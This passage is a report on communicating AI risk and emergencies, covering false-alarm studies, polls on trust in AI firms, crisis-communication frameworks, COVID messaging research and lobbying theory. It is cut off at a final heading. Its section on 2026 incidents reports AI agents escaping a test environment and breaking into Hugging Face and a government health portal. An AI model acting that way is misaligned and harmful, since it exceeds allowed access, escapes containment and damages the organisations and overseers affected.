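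Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties across parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths, after adjusting for other differences such as tornado strength. They didn't measure whether people took shelter, so something else about those areas could explain part of the difference.

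Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes. They seem to have done this in recent years, according to Simmons in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. He says their skill hasn't changed but they now set "a higher threshold for warning". People get less notice but, if he is right about false alarms, are more likely to act on the warnings they receive.

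Other researchers have found a weaker effect. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied people on the Carolina coast in 1996, when officials ordered evacuations for two hurricanes within a few months. The first largely spared many places that had prepared for it, but this false alarm did little to stop people from leaving for the second. Perhaps people forgive a false alarm if they can see on the news that the storm was real and only just missed them.

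In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program. They followed the advice less when it had given many false alarms, but a modest cut in false alarms made no clear difference. Telling them the probability of freezing temperatures helped more, leading them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

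This is encouraging for people who warn about AI, since they can state a probability much more easily than they can avoid false alarms. But the volunteers could learn over many nights that a 30% chance of ice meant ice about three times in ten, and nobody can test the probability of an AI disaster that way. False alarms are also harder to recognise when a warning has no end date.

### An invented series of five warnings

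Suppose a government agency expects to issue five warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks over several years, each asking people to take their home devices offline for an evening. Only one of the five attacks will happen, and the agency can't tell in advance which one. All the numbers here are invented.

If the agency makes every attack sound certain, 60% of people comply with the first warning, and compliance falls by a fifth after each false alarm. If it gives the odds and says what it doesn't know, only 50% comply at first, but compliance falls by just a twentieth after each false alarm, because the agency never claimed that the attack was certain.

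| Warning, if all earlier ones were false | Attack made to sound certain | Odds given openly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 38% | 45% |
| 4 | 31% | 43% |
| 5 | 25% | 41% |

The certain version protects more people if the real attack follows the first warning. If the attack follows the second, the two versions protect almost the same number of people, and from the third warning on, the open version protects more.

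The agency has to choose at the start, because if it waits until after two warnings to switch to openness, it has already lost the trust. If the real attack is equally likely to follow any of the five warnings, average compliance on the night it happens is about 40% for the certain version and 45% for the open one. With only three warnings, the certain version does slightly better, at 49% to 48%. The certain version's early gain is therefore worth having only if the agency will rarely need to warn people again.

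The result depends heavily on how much compliance the agency loses after each false alarm. If exaggeration lost the agency a tenth of its compliance each time instead of a fifth, the certain version would stay ahead until the fifth warning. If both versions lost only a twentieth, the certain version would stay ahead indefinitely. The tornado and hurricane studies disagree about the size of this loss, so the example can't show that exaggeration always fails, only that a sender should find out how large the loss is.

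The example also assumes that the sender who exaggerates is the one who loses trust. A campaign group that wants to win a single vote in parliament may gain from making a disaster sound certain, then shut down. If the public lumps all AI warnings together, a cyber agency that needs people to act two years later will lose some of their trust as a result.

### Who people believe about AI

Americans doubt AI companies' motives more than their ability. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters in which 54% named Google as the company they trusted most for online search. Only 10% named Google as the company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, though it still came first, and 59% picked none of the eight companies or weren't sure. Respondents could name only one company, so those who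 didn't name Google don't necessarily distrust it. Veleonis also sells advice on public opinion to companies, which gives it a reason to make the problem look serious.

Other pollsters found similar doubts. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 5% of Americans thought organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, and 47% thought they weren't (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*). Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. AI is the tenth most distrusted of the 198 kinds of business and product that Morning Consult tracks. Trust in the industry peaked in October 2025 and then weakened while use kept rising (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). In Britain, about three in five people say they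 aren't fans of the AI giants (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

The results for individual companies conflict. In the Veleonis survey, voters viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI negatively, by margins of 20 to 42 points. But Anthropic came 15th out of 100 well-known brands in a reputation ranking that Axios (2026) published the same month. A survey on responsible AI may be more likely than a general brand ranking to remind people of what they dislike about these companies. Communicators should check what the pollsters asked before citing either result.

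Republicans have also become more trusting of AI companies than Democrats. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The same statement from OpenAI may therefore reassure Republicans and annoy Democrats.

Many people evidently agree with AI companies that AI is dangerous but don't trust them to deal with the danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans in September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll can't show whether the companies' appeal changed anyone's mind.

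#### Governments have a trust problem too

Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. Large majorities of Britons also want stronger laws and doubt that the government can control AI. These views are consistent, because a person can think that Congress will probably do a bad job and still prefer it to companies regulating themselves.

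An article in IPS Journal argues that distrust of government is a large part of why Americans dislike AI. Its reasoning is that people can't assess the technology, so they rely on whether they trust the institutions in charge of it. It notes that South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are more enthusiastic about AI, and that at least half of the people surveyed in each country trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. But four countries is a small sample, and they differ from the United States in many other ways. If the argument is right, a developer can't fix the problem by improving its own messages.

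A government that both promotes AI and warns about it also has a conflict of interest, though a less obvious one than a company's. A minister who has promised economic growth from AI has a reason to play down the risks. People who distrust both governments and companies may trust independent testers more, if they know such testers exist.

### Are developers' warnings marketing?

Critics of AI companies say that their warnings are a form of advertising. A warning that a model could break into any bank also makes the model sound very powerful, and the bank may want to buy it. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. Strict rules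 can suit a large company because they cost it a smaller share of its income than they cost a small rival.

The companies do have something to gain. Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers that its models are less risky than its competitors', according to Gioino (2026) in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. Restricting access to a model also makes a company's claims about it harder to check.

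Some warnings, however, cost the company money, which makes them less likely to be advertising. OpenAI shelved a finished model after its own tests went badly. Its announcement that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company was more likely to attract investigators than customers. People with less to gain give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, according to Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet — for good reason*. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity.

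If the warnings are marketing, it is also hard to explain why they don't make the companies popular. Gioino makes almost the opposite criticism of Anthropic, that its constant talk about safety makes the public think AI is unsafe. She compares it with the airlines, which by the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance in their advertisements in case passengers thought of crashes. Amodei disagrees. He says people dislike AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, not because he and other executives talk about the risks.

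Neither explanation has good evidence behind it, and both could be partly true. But the airline comparison is a poor guide for anyone who cares about trustworthiness. Airlines can keep crashes out of their advertisements because regulators inspect their aircraft and investigators publish what went wrong. If AI companies stopped discussing risks, the public would have far fewer ways to learn about them. Gioino's own example of Pan Am is also a warning against reassurance. The airline spent the 1980s telling passengers that it was secure, and in 1988 a bomb on one of its aircraft killed 270 people.

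A company may believe its warning and still profit from it, so guessing at its motives won't show whether the warning is true. Psychologists have found that people believe a source more when it argues against its own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. By that standard, a laboratory's call for rules that would delay its own products deserves more weight than a call for rules that would mainly burden its rivals.

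A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much a conflict of interest should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The laboratory would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, because the warning attracts attention either way. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5:

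**0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a 27% chance of danger**

Now suppose that, instead of the laboratory, an independent tester with nothing to sell issues the warning. The tester would do so 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and only 10% of the time if it were not:

**0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a 69% chance of danger**

The laboratory's warning should change the reader's estimate a little, and the tester's should change it a lot. Even if the laboratory issued the same warning about every model, the estimate should stay at 20%. The company has something to gain from calling the model dangerous, but that is no reason to conclude that the model is safe. The same reasoning applies when a laboratory says its model is safe to release, since it has an even more obvious reason to say so.

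## Telling the public during an emergency

Crisis communication takes place while harm is under way. People may have to decide within hours, for example, whether a caller is really from their bank, while the people in charge are still finding out what happened. The public therefore has less time to work out how much of a message to believe than when a laboratory warns about a new model.

### Six rules and four phases

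Many health officials work from the CDC's *CERC* (2018), the introduction to a manual on crisis and emergency risk communication. It has six rules:

- Be first, because people often stick with the source they heard from first.
- Be right, which includes saying what nobody knows yet and how officials are trying to find out.
- Be credible, by staying honest throughout.
- Express empathy, by acknowledging in words what people are going through.
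- Promote action, because having something useful to do calms people and gives them some control.
- Show respect, especially to people who feel vulnerable.

Officials can tell the public early and still be correct by saying, for example, "some hospital computers have stopped working and we don't yet know why." Checking facts takes time, and they risk being wrong only if they guess at the cause before it has been checked.

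The CDC also divides an emergency into phases. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Phase | What the CDC advises | In an AI-assisted attack on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Draft and test messages, train spokespeople, agree who approves statements | Try out a notice about cancelled appointments on patients |
| Initial | Express empathy, explain the risk simply, give people something to do, describe the response | Say which hospitals are open and how to reach them |
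| Maintenance | Explain continuing risks, address groups separately, give background, correct rumours | Give separate advice to people who need dialysis this week |
| Resolution | Keep people vigilant, discuss lessons, revise the plan | Publish what went wrong |

Under the CDC's scheme, ordinary risk communication is supposed to help people make decisions, but in an emergency officials also have to explain the situation and persuade people to act. These two aims rarely conflict in a burning building, where nearly everyone wants to get out. People still need the explanation, since someone who thinks the smoke is in the stairwell won't take the stairs.

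*From the CDC to emerging infectious disease publics* (Ammari, Gutowska and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found the model offers too little guidance for an emergency that lasts months. An AI emergency could easily last that long, for example if criminals copied a dangerous AI model and nobody could get it back.

The CDC has also had trouble following its own advice. Its manual quotes the agency's director, Thomas Frieden, as a model of empathy for saying in July 2014 that Ebola posed little risk to the general US population. This was true, but that autumn two nurses in Dallas caught the virus from a patient. According to research that Ammari and colleagues review, when the CDC's protocols failed, the agency repeated what it already knew about Ebola instead of addressing what had changed. Projecting certainty like this can increase doubt. When a model gets out of a test environment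 that an AI company has called secure, the company will also be tempted to repeat what it said before instead of addressing what has changed.

### Hazard and outrage

In *Four Kinds of Risk Communication*, the American consultant Sandman (2003) sorts situations by how dangerous they are and how upset people are. He calls the danger "hazard", which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. "Outrage" covers the other things that make a risk upsetting, such as whether people chose it, can control it and trust those responsible. Sandman thinks people judge how much danger they are in mainly by how upset they feel.

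| Hazard | Outrage | Sandman's term | The communicator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Precaution advocacy | Get the attention of people who aren't interested, and often upset them more |
| Medium | Medium | Stakeholder relations | Discuss the details and answer questions |
| Low | High | Outrage management | Listen, apologise and share control |
| High | High | Crisis communication | Help people bear their fear and give them things to do |

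Precaution advocacy, which he originally called public relations, is clearly mobilising. Stakeholder relations is closest to explaining.

Before an incident, the public's outrage about frontier AI is fairly low in Sandman's sense, because hardly anyone raises the subject unprompted. Experts disagree about the hazard. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% will think the job is precaution advocacy, while someone who puts it near zero will think campaigners are creating outrage that somebody else will have to manage. Sandman's scheme can't settle this disagreement, because communicators have to know the hazard before they can use the scheme. It works better for narrower risks such as voice-clone fraud, where the danger is well established.

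During an incident, outrage can rise within hours whether or not the hazard is high, and officials may need a day or two to find out how high it is. Sandman advises them to warn people at risk before reassuring people who are merely upset, so it makes sense to treat a serious-looking incident as a crisis until there is evidence that it isn't one.

He assumes that people in a crisis will put aside any anger at the communicator until it is over. That is plausible for a health agency in a hurricane, but it fits badly when an AI company's own model did the damage. The company would have to apologise and give instructions in the same statement, to people with good reason to doubt it. It would be better if a government agency gave the instructions and the company supplied the facts.

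### Would a frank warning cause panic?

Officials who withhold information often say they want to avoid panic. Strictly defined, panic is fear so strong that people flee or grab what they can without regard for others. Disaster researchers have found that such panic is rare.

John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the London bombings of July 2005. Three of the bombs exploded on Underground trains and left passengers in dark, smoky tunnels, unsure whether help was coming. Survivors described strangers comforting each other and giving first aid, and few described selfish behaviour. Drury thinks the shared danger made passengers feel they belonged to one group. Survivors may leave their own selfishness out of such accounts, but they have less reason to omit selfishness they saw in others.

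The belief that crowds panic is nevertheless common, including among professionals. Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed police officers, safety staff and members of the public for a 2013 paper and found that they generally held this belief. Those who did tended to favour more coercive and paternalistic ways of managing crowds.

In *Elites and Panic* (2008), which draws on their research into the 2001 anthrax letters, Clarke and Chess argue that leaders fear panic, sometimes cause it and sometimes panic themselves. The last claim is the hardest to prove, because whether a drastic decision looks like panic or prudence can depend on what happens next. Their argument is still a useful reminder that frightened officials can do more damage than frightened citizens, because they control the information.

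In a 2002 article on bioterrorism, Glass and Schoch-Spana advised planners to treat the public as a capable ally, involve civic organisations and expect families to nurse the sick at home. They admitted that nobody knew how people would react to an unprecedented attack. Nobody knows how people would react to an unprecedented AI emergency either.

The CDC's *CERC* (2014), an earlier chapter on the psychology of a crisis, warns that people may fall back on "fight-or-flight reasoning". This is consistent with the research on panic, because people can think less clearly without panicking. It is a good reason to keep instructions short, but it doesn't justify withholding them.

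Bank runs are a better argument for caution. Suppose a bank can pay out 15% of its deposits in a day, and a customer hears that AI-assisted hackers have broken into its systems. If she expects 20% of the other customers to withdraw their money, it is sensible for her to withdraw hers first. The bank runs out of cash even though nobody has panicked. In March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day.

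Announcing the attack could start a bank run, but so could a rumour if officials said nothing. An official who announces the attack should say at once which deposits the government guarantees and how people can pay for things in the meantime. That removes much of the reason to withdraw money, though not for customers who have more than the guarantee covers.

### How Britain and Denmark communicated about COVID-19

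On 16 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, urged people to avoid unnecessary contact and stay away from pubs and theatres (INGSA, *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory*, 2020). Six days later SPI-B, the government's behavioural science advisory group, wrote a short paper on how to get more people to comply.

SPI-B's *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020) begins by criticising the official guidance as vague. The advisers wanted it to tell people to "do" things instead of "try to" do them, and to explain why. They also thought a substantial number of people still didn't feel personally threatened. They wrote that the government needed to increase the perceived threat among the complacent "using hard-hitting emotional messaging".

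Critics of the lockdowns have often quoted that phrase, but less often the next sentence, in which the advisers add that such messages must also make clear what people can do to reduce the threat. The advisers based this on the fear appeal analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok.

The advisers rated ten options on six criteria, and their ratings give less support for frightening people than the text does. They rated two gentler options, stressing responsibility to others and promoting protective actions in positive terms, the same as raising the sense of threat on five criteria, including effectiveness. On the sixth, side effects, they rated the gentler options as positive but wrote that raising the sense of threat "could be negative". They didn't see the three as alternatives, though, because they thought different people would respond to different appeals.

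The ratings were rapid judgements, and the advisers acknowledged that the report had received only limited scrutiny. The public couldn't scrutinise it at first. The copy in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023) carries an instruction not to share it outside government and its scientific advisory group.

It's hard to say how much the paper influenced what followed. The advisory group was due to discuss it on 23 March, and Johnson ordered people to stay at home that evening. SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) reported high adherence by 1 April, but by then people had a legal duty to comply and had seen the news from Italian hospitals. The slogan "Stay home, protect the NHS, save lives" gave an instruction and a reason to care about others. Later messages relied more on fear and guilt. In January 2021, the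 government ran advertisements showing patients in oxygen masks and asked viewers to look them in the eyes. *The Telegraph* later published a private message from the month before in which the health secretary, Matt Hancock, proposed using a new variant to frighten everyone.

Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, put more emphasis on solidarity. When she announced school closures on 11 March 2020, she asked Danes to stand together by keeping their distance, and said the government would make mistakes. She also described the virus as a grave threat, so her message differed from Britain's in degree. The Danish government did make a serious mistake that November, when it ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink and then admitted it lacked the legal authority for much of the cull.

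Denmark had far fewer Covid deaths per person than Britain in 2020. But it also locked down earlier and started with unusually high trust in government, so we can't attribute much of the difference to the wording of its public messages.

### Did fear or efficacy predict compliance?

*Compliance without fear* (Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen, 2021) surveyed 26,508 people in eight democracies, including Britain and Denmark, between 19 March and 16 May 2020. People who felt more threatened by the virus reported more protective behaviour. So did people with higher self-efficacy, and among them fear made little difference to how much protective behaviour they reported.

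*Protective behavior during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Denmark* found a similar pattern. Feeling threatened mattered less for people who thought that changing their behaviour worked or was little burden, or who trusted the authorities.

These invented numbers show what such a pattern looks like:

| Invented share who keep their distance | Not worried | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt they can follow the advice | 50% | 70% |
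| Sure they can follow it | 85% | 88% |

Among people who doubt they can follow the advice, compliance is 20 points higher for those who are worried than for those who aren't. Among people who feel able to follow it, the difference is only three points. Among people who aren't worried, compliance is 35 points higher for those who feel able to follow the advice than for those who don't.

The COVID-19 survey results fit poorly with fear appeal theory. In the experiments that Peters and colleagues analysed, threat worked only when efficacy was high, whereas in the surveys it mattered most when efficacy was low. One possible reason is that nearly everyone who felt able to follow the rules did so, leaving little for fear to add. The results may also differ because the experiments tested the effect of a message, while the surveys compared people who differed in many other ways.

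Self-efficacy may also partly result from compliance, since someone who has kept their distance for a month knows they can do it. Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed some people more than once and found that their behaviour changed along with their self-efficacy. That makes a causal effect more likely, although a new job that can be done from home would raise both self-efficacy and compliance.

Norwegian studies also suggest that fear played a small part in compliance. *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism* (Sætrevik and Bjørkheim, 2022) surveyed 4,083 people in March 2020 and found that perceived risk had a small effect on compliance. *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures* (Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik, 2026) surveyed people four times during the first year of the pandemic. Those who saw more risk at one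 point were no more likely to comply at the next. This result could still hide a real effect, because a frightened person who stays at home may feel safe there and report a low risk.

Other evidence supports a role for fear in compliance. *COVID-19 risk perception and public compliance with preventive measures* found that people in several Middle Eastern and North African countries complied more if they were more concerned about catching the virus. In *To comply or not comply?*, Kleitman, Fullerton and colleagues (2021) grouped 1,575 people in four English-speaking countries by their behaviour and attitudes. The compliant group, about 90%, was both more worried and more convinced that the measures worked, so the study doesn't help separate the effect of worry from that of confidence in the measures.

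On balance, officials have more reason to make advice easy to follow than to make people more afraid. Michael Bang Petersen, one of the researchers behind the eight-country study, told Aarhus University that authorities needn't fear panic and should describe the actual challenges and how people should act. After an AI incident, though, people may first need to hear why it concerns them, whereas by late March 2020 most already knew that the virus was dangerous.

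### How the 2026 incidents became public

#### Hugging Face

AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI admitted this the same month, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Fortune reports that OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published fuller accounts on 26 August.

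Hugging Face did well to announce the attack three days after it ended, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely culprits. The full explanation took another six weeks, which is reasonable for a complicated investigation. But the dates don't show whether the early announcement gave users what they needed most, clear instructions on matters such as whether to replace their passwords.

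#### Australia's Medicare portal

Disclosure took much longer when an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show who knew what and when:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
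| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator find out | 92 |
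| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Albanese called that unacceptable and said the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". That would be a fair reason for delaying a full report, but not for waiting 29 days to tell the agency that its portal might have a security flaw. Other attackers could have found the same flaw in the meantime.

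The government then took two weeks to tell the public. Some of this delay was defensible, since announcing a flaw before fixing it helps attackers. But the emails show that staff were also worried about publicity, because OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. It would also have helped to agree beforehand who should see such an email, as the CDC advises for the preparation phase.

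The announcement itself was fairly good. Albanese said that the evidence so far showed no wider compromise and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In Sandman's terms, this was a low hazard with considerable outrage, so reassurance backed by facts was appropriate.

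None of these statements included instructions for patients. Patients probably didn't need to do anything, but many people who hear "Medicare" and "hacked" will wonder whether to change a password, so it would have been worth telling them they didn't need to.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting is currently voluntary. The government plans to introduce such a duty, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. At most, a duty to tell the government would have shortened the first 83 days, and it wouldn't by itself require anyone to tell the public.

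#### Attacks and rumours in November

A British case came closer to a real emergency, because people lost services they needed. On Friday 27 November, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which took some online services down as a precaution. People couldn't claim a benefit, report a relative's death or check their pension account online, according to TVN24's *Premier*. Ministers confirmed an attempt to break in that day, and the department put 600 extra staff on its telephone helpline. It also said regular payments would arrive as normal, which was probably what most claimants wanted to know.

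The prime minister, Andy Burnham, waited until Monday to say that the attackers had used AI. He based this on the speed and nature of the attack, which is suggestive evidence but not proof. He also told MPs that personal data had been protected, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattack on UK pensions system ‘enabled using AI,’ says Burnham*, although an expert review was still to come. If the review finds otherwise, "we have found no sign that anyone took personal data" will look like the better wording. At the same hearing, Burnham called for an urgent international agreement on AI, as Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports, so he was informing people about an attack while mobilising support for a policy.

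Earlier that month, false rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, which protects data across the internet, after an Anthropic employee shared a highly theoretical paper on encryption with a small group of experts. Company security teams had few facts to give their worried boards. James Lyne, who runs the security research firm SANS Institute, told CNN that he wished the laboratories had denied the rumours sooner (CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*). Failing to correct rumours as they spread is one of the CDC's five pitfalls, and a laboratory is often the only organisation that can correct them.

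### A sample first statement

Suppose hackers attack a company that handles card payments, and the national cyber agency has to make a public statement that morning. The table gives an invented statement line by line, with the reason for each line. The evidence is stronger for the lines on uncertainty and action than for the expression of sympathy, which rests mainly on the CDC's professional advice. If an AI company's own model had caused the attack, the company should admit that separately and apologise.

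| Line | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Hackers broke into a payments company early this morning, and some card payments are failing." | People often stick with the source they hear from first, according to the CDC. |
| "We know this is worrying if you need to buy food or medicine today." | The CDC advises officials to acknowledge what people are going through. |
| "The hackers may have used AI, but we haven't confirmed that." | Projecting certainty can increase doubt if the facts change, as in the research that Ammari and colleagues review. |
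| "Engineers expect repairs to take between one and three days." | In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a range lowered trust less than a vague sentence did. |
| "We have found no sign that they reached anyone's bank account, and we are still checking." | Sandman advises against reassuring people too much in a crisis. |
| "If your card fails, use cash or a bank transfer." | People who felt able to follow advice complied more, even without much fear, according to Jørgensen and colleagues. |
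| "If someone rings about the attack and asks for money or a password, hang up and call your bank on the number on your card." | The SPI-B advisers wanted guidance to say exactly who should do what, and why. |
| "If you have cash to spare, check whether a neighbour needs help." | Survivors of the London bombings helped strangers, and Glass and Schoch-Spana advise treating the public as an ally. |
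| "We will give another update at noon, even if we have nothing new." | People may start to speculate when there are gaps in information, according to the CDC. |

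## Arguments over persuasion, consent and political pressure

Few people object when officials tell them what to do in an emergency. It is much more controversial to persuade people to demand a law, or accept a burden, years before a disaster that may never happen. Research on messaging can't settle that controversy by itself, because people also disagree about how much time there is, who should decide which risks to take, and whether public pressure produces good laws.

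### The case for mobilising

Those who favour mobilising the public argue that time may be short. If companies could build systems within a few years that they can't control, a campaign to educate the whole public would finish too late. The harm may also be irreversible. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can undo extinction or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. AI companies will also lobby against costly rules whether or not voters are paying attention. Mobilisers conclude that AI needs to become a more prominent political issue, so that politicians worry about voters as well as lobbyists.

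Experts disagree by decades about how much time there is. The point about irreversibility is stronger, but it applies to restrictions too. If a pause delays a cancer drug by two years, the loss is permanent for patients who die in the meantime. A careful company that pauses may also lose its lead to a careless one. Mobilisers can reply that extinction would be far worse. That is true, but the argument then depends on how likely extinction is, and experts disagree about that.

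The last step, from public attention to better laws, is easier to test, because political scientists have studied it on other issues.

### Does public attention weaken industry?

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He studied the rules on corporate takeovers, which few voters follow. On such quiet issues, politicians tend to rely on companies for expertise. Once voters care, politicians look for other advice because they could lose their seats. AI regulation looks like a quiet issue because it is technical and hardly any Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

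Research on the European Union partly supports him. *When and why does business lose* examined 70 proposed laws and the positions of more than a thousand companies, associations and campaign groups. Business did worse than citizen groups overall, but could protect its interests when few groups opposed it or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

*How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) applies Culpepper's theory to the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. The European Commission proposed the law in January 2012, and American technology companies lobbied to weaken it. By June 2013 the bill had attracted more than 3,000 amendments. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), the member of the European Parliament in charge of the bill said that 80% of them came from outside the EU, mostly from Silicon Valley. That month, newspapers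 published Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance of data held by technology companies. Rossi found that coverage of internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries. In March 2014 the Parliament passed a strong version of the bill with only ten votes against.

AI campaigners shouldn't expect the same from a series of advertisements. Rossi counted newspaper articles, and coverage can increase without voters ranking the issue any higher. No privacy campaign could have planned the leaks, and the Commission had already drafted the law. The law's main opponents were also foreign. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* that high salience weakened foreign firms because it made EU institutions worry about their own legitimacy. American AI companies don't have that disadvantage when they lobby Congress, because they are domestic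 firms.

The GDPR didn't take effect until May 2018, almost five years after the leaks, and that delay is a problem for anyone who thinks time is short. Scandals have sometimes produced laws much faster. In April 2010, Republicans were blocking a financial reform bill in the US Senate when a senator questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which employees disparaged the bank's own deals. The bill became law within three months. According to a book by Culpepper and Taeku Lee that Prospect reviewed, no one in Congress had changed their mind about the bill's merits, but opposing it had become too politically damaging. Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2023) give a similar example from 2002, when the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to quickly pass a corporate governance law that House Republicans had opposed only weeks earlier. In each case a bill already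 existed, so a group that wants a frontier AI law should probably draft one before the next serious incident.

#### What a scandal does to voters

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tested how voters react to a technology scandal. The participants were 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the US. Some read about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read a neutral article about a retailer.

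Reading about the scandal raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the US and by 0.10 in Britain. It also made the issue more important to people personally, and left and right reacted similarly. Among centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36% to 50%. That rise may overstate the effect, because it doesn't subtract any change in the control group. The researchers measured reactions in the same survey that presented the article, so the results don't show whether people still cared a month later, which would matter to a politician deciding how to vote.

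#### Companies can win loud fights too

In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) adds two limits to his own theory. Public attention is finite, so voters can influence only a few issues at a time. And when an issue is salient, companies have to compete for public opinion, but they have learned to campaign in public and may win. In Switzerland, business associations helped turn voters against a proposed inheritance tax by arguing that it would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. AI companies could say the same about a licensing law, or warn that it would let China take the lead.

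### Do majorities get what they want?

A more pessimistic objection is that politicians mostly ignore ordinary voters. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 proposed changes to US policy with what the government then did. After they controlled for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no separate effect. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that 86% support for AI safety standards will produce a law.

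Critics point out that affluent and average Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences mattered. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

The polls measured whether people supported a change, not how much they cared, so neither side's numbers refute the case for mobilising. If support alone rarely changes policy, campaigners have more reason to make people care about the issue. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. If the affluent also have more influence over policy, as Gilens and Page's result suggests, the AI laws that pass may be laxer than the average voter wants.

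### A campaign that changed the law in California

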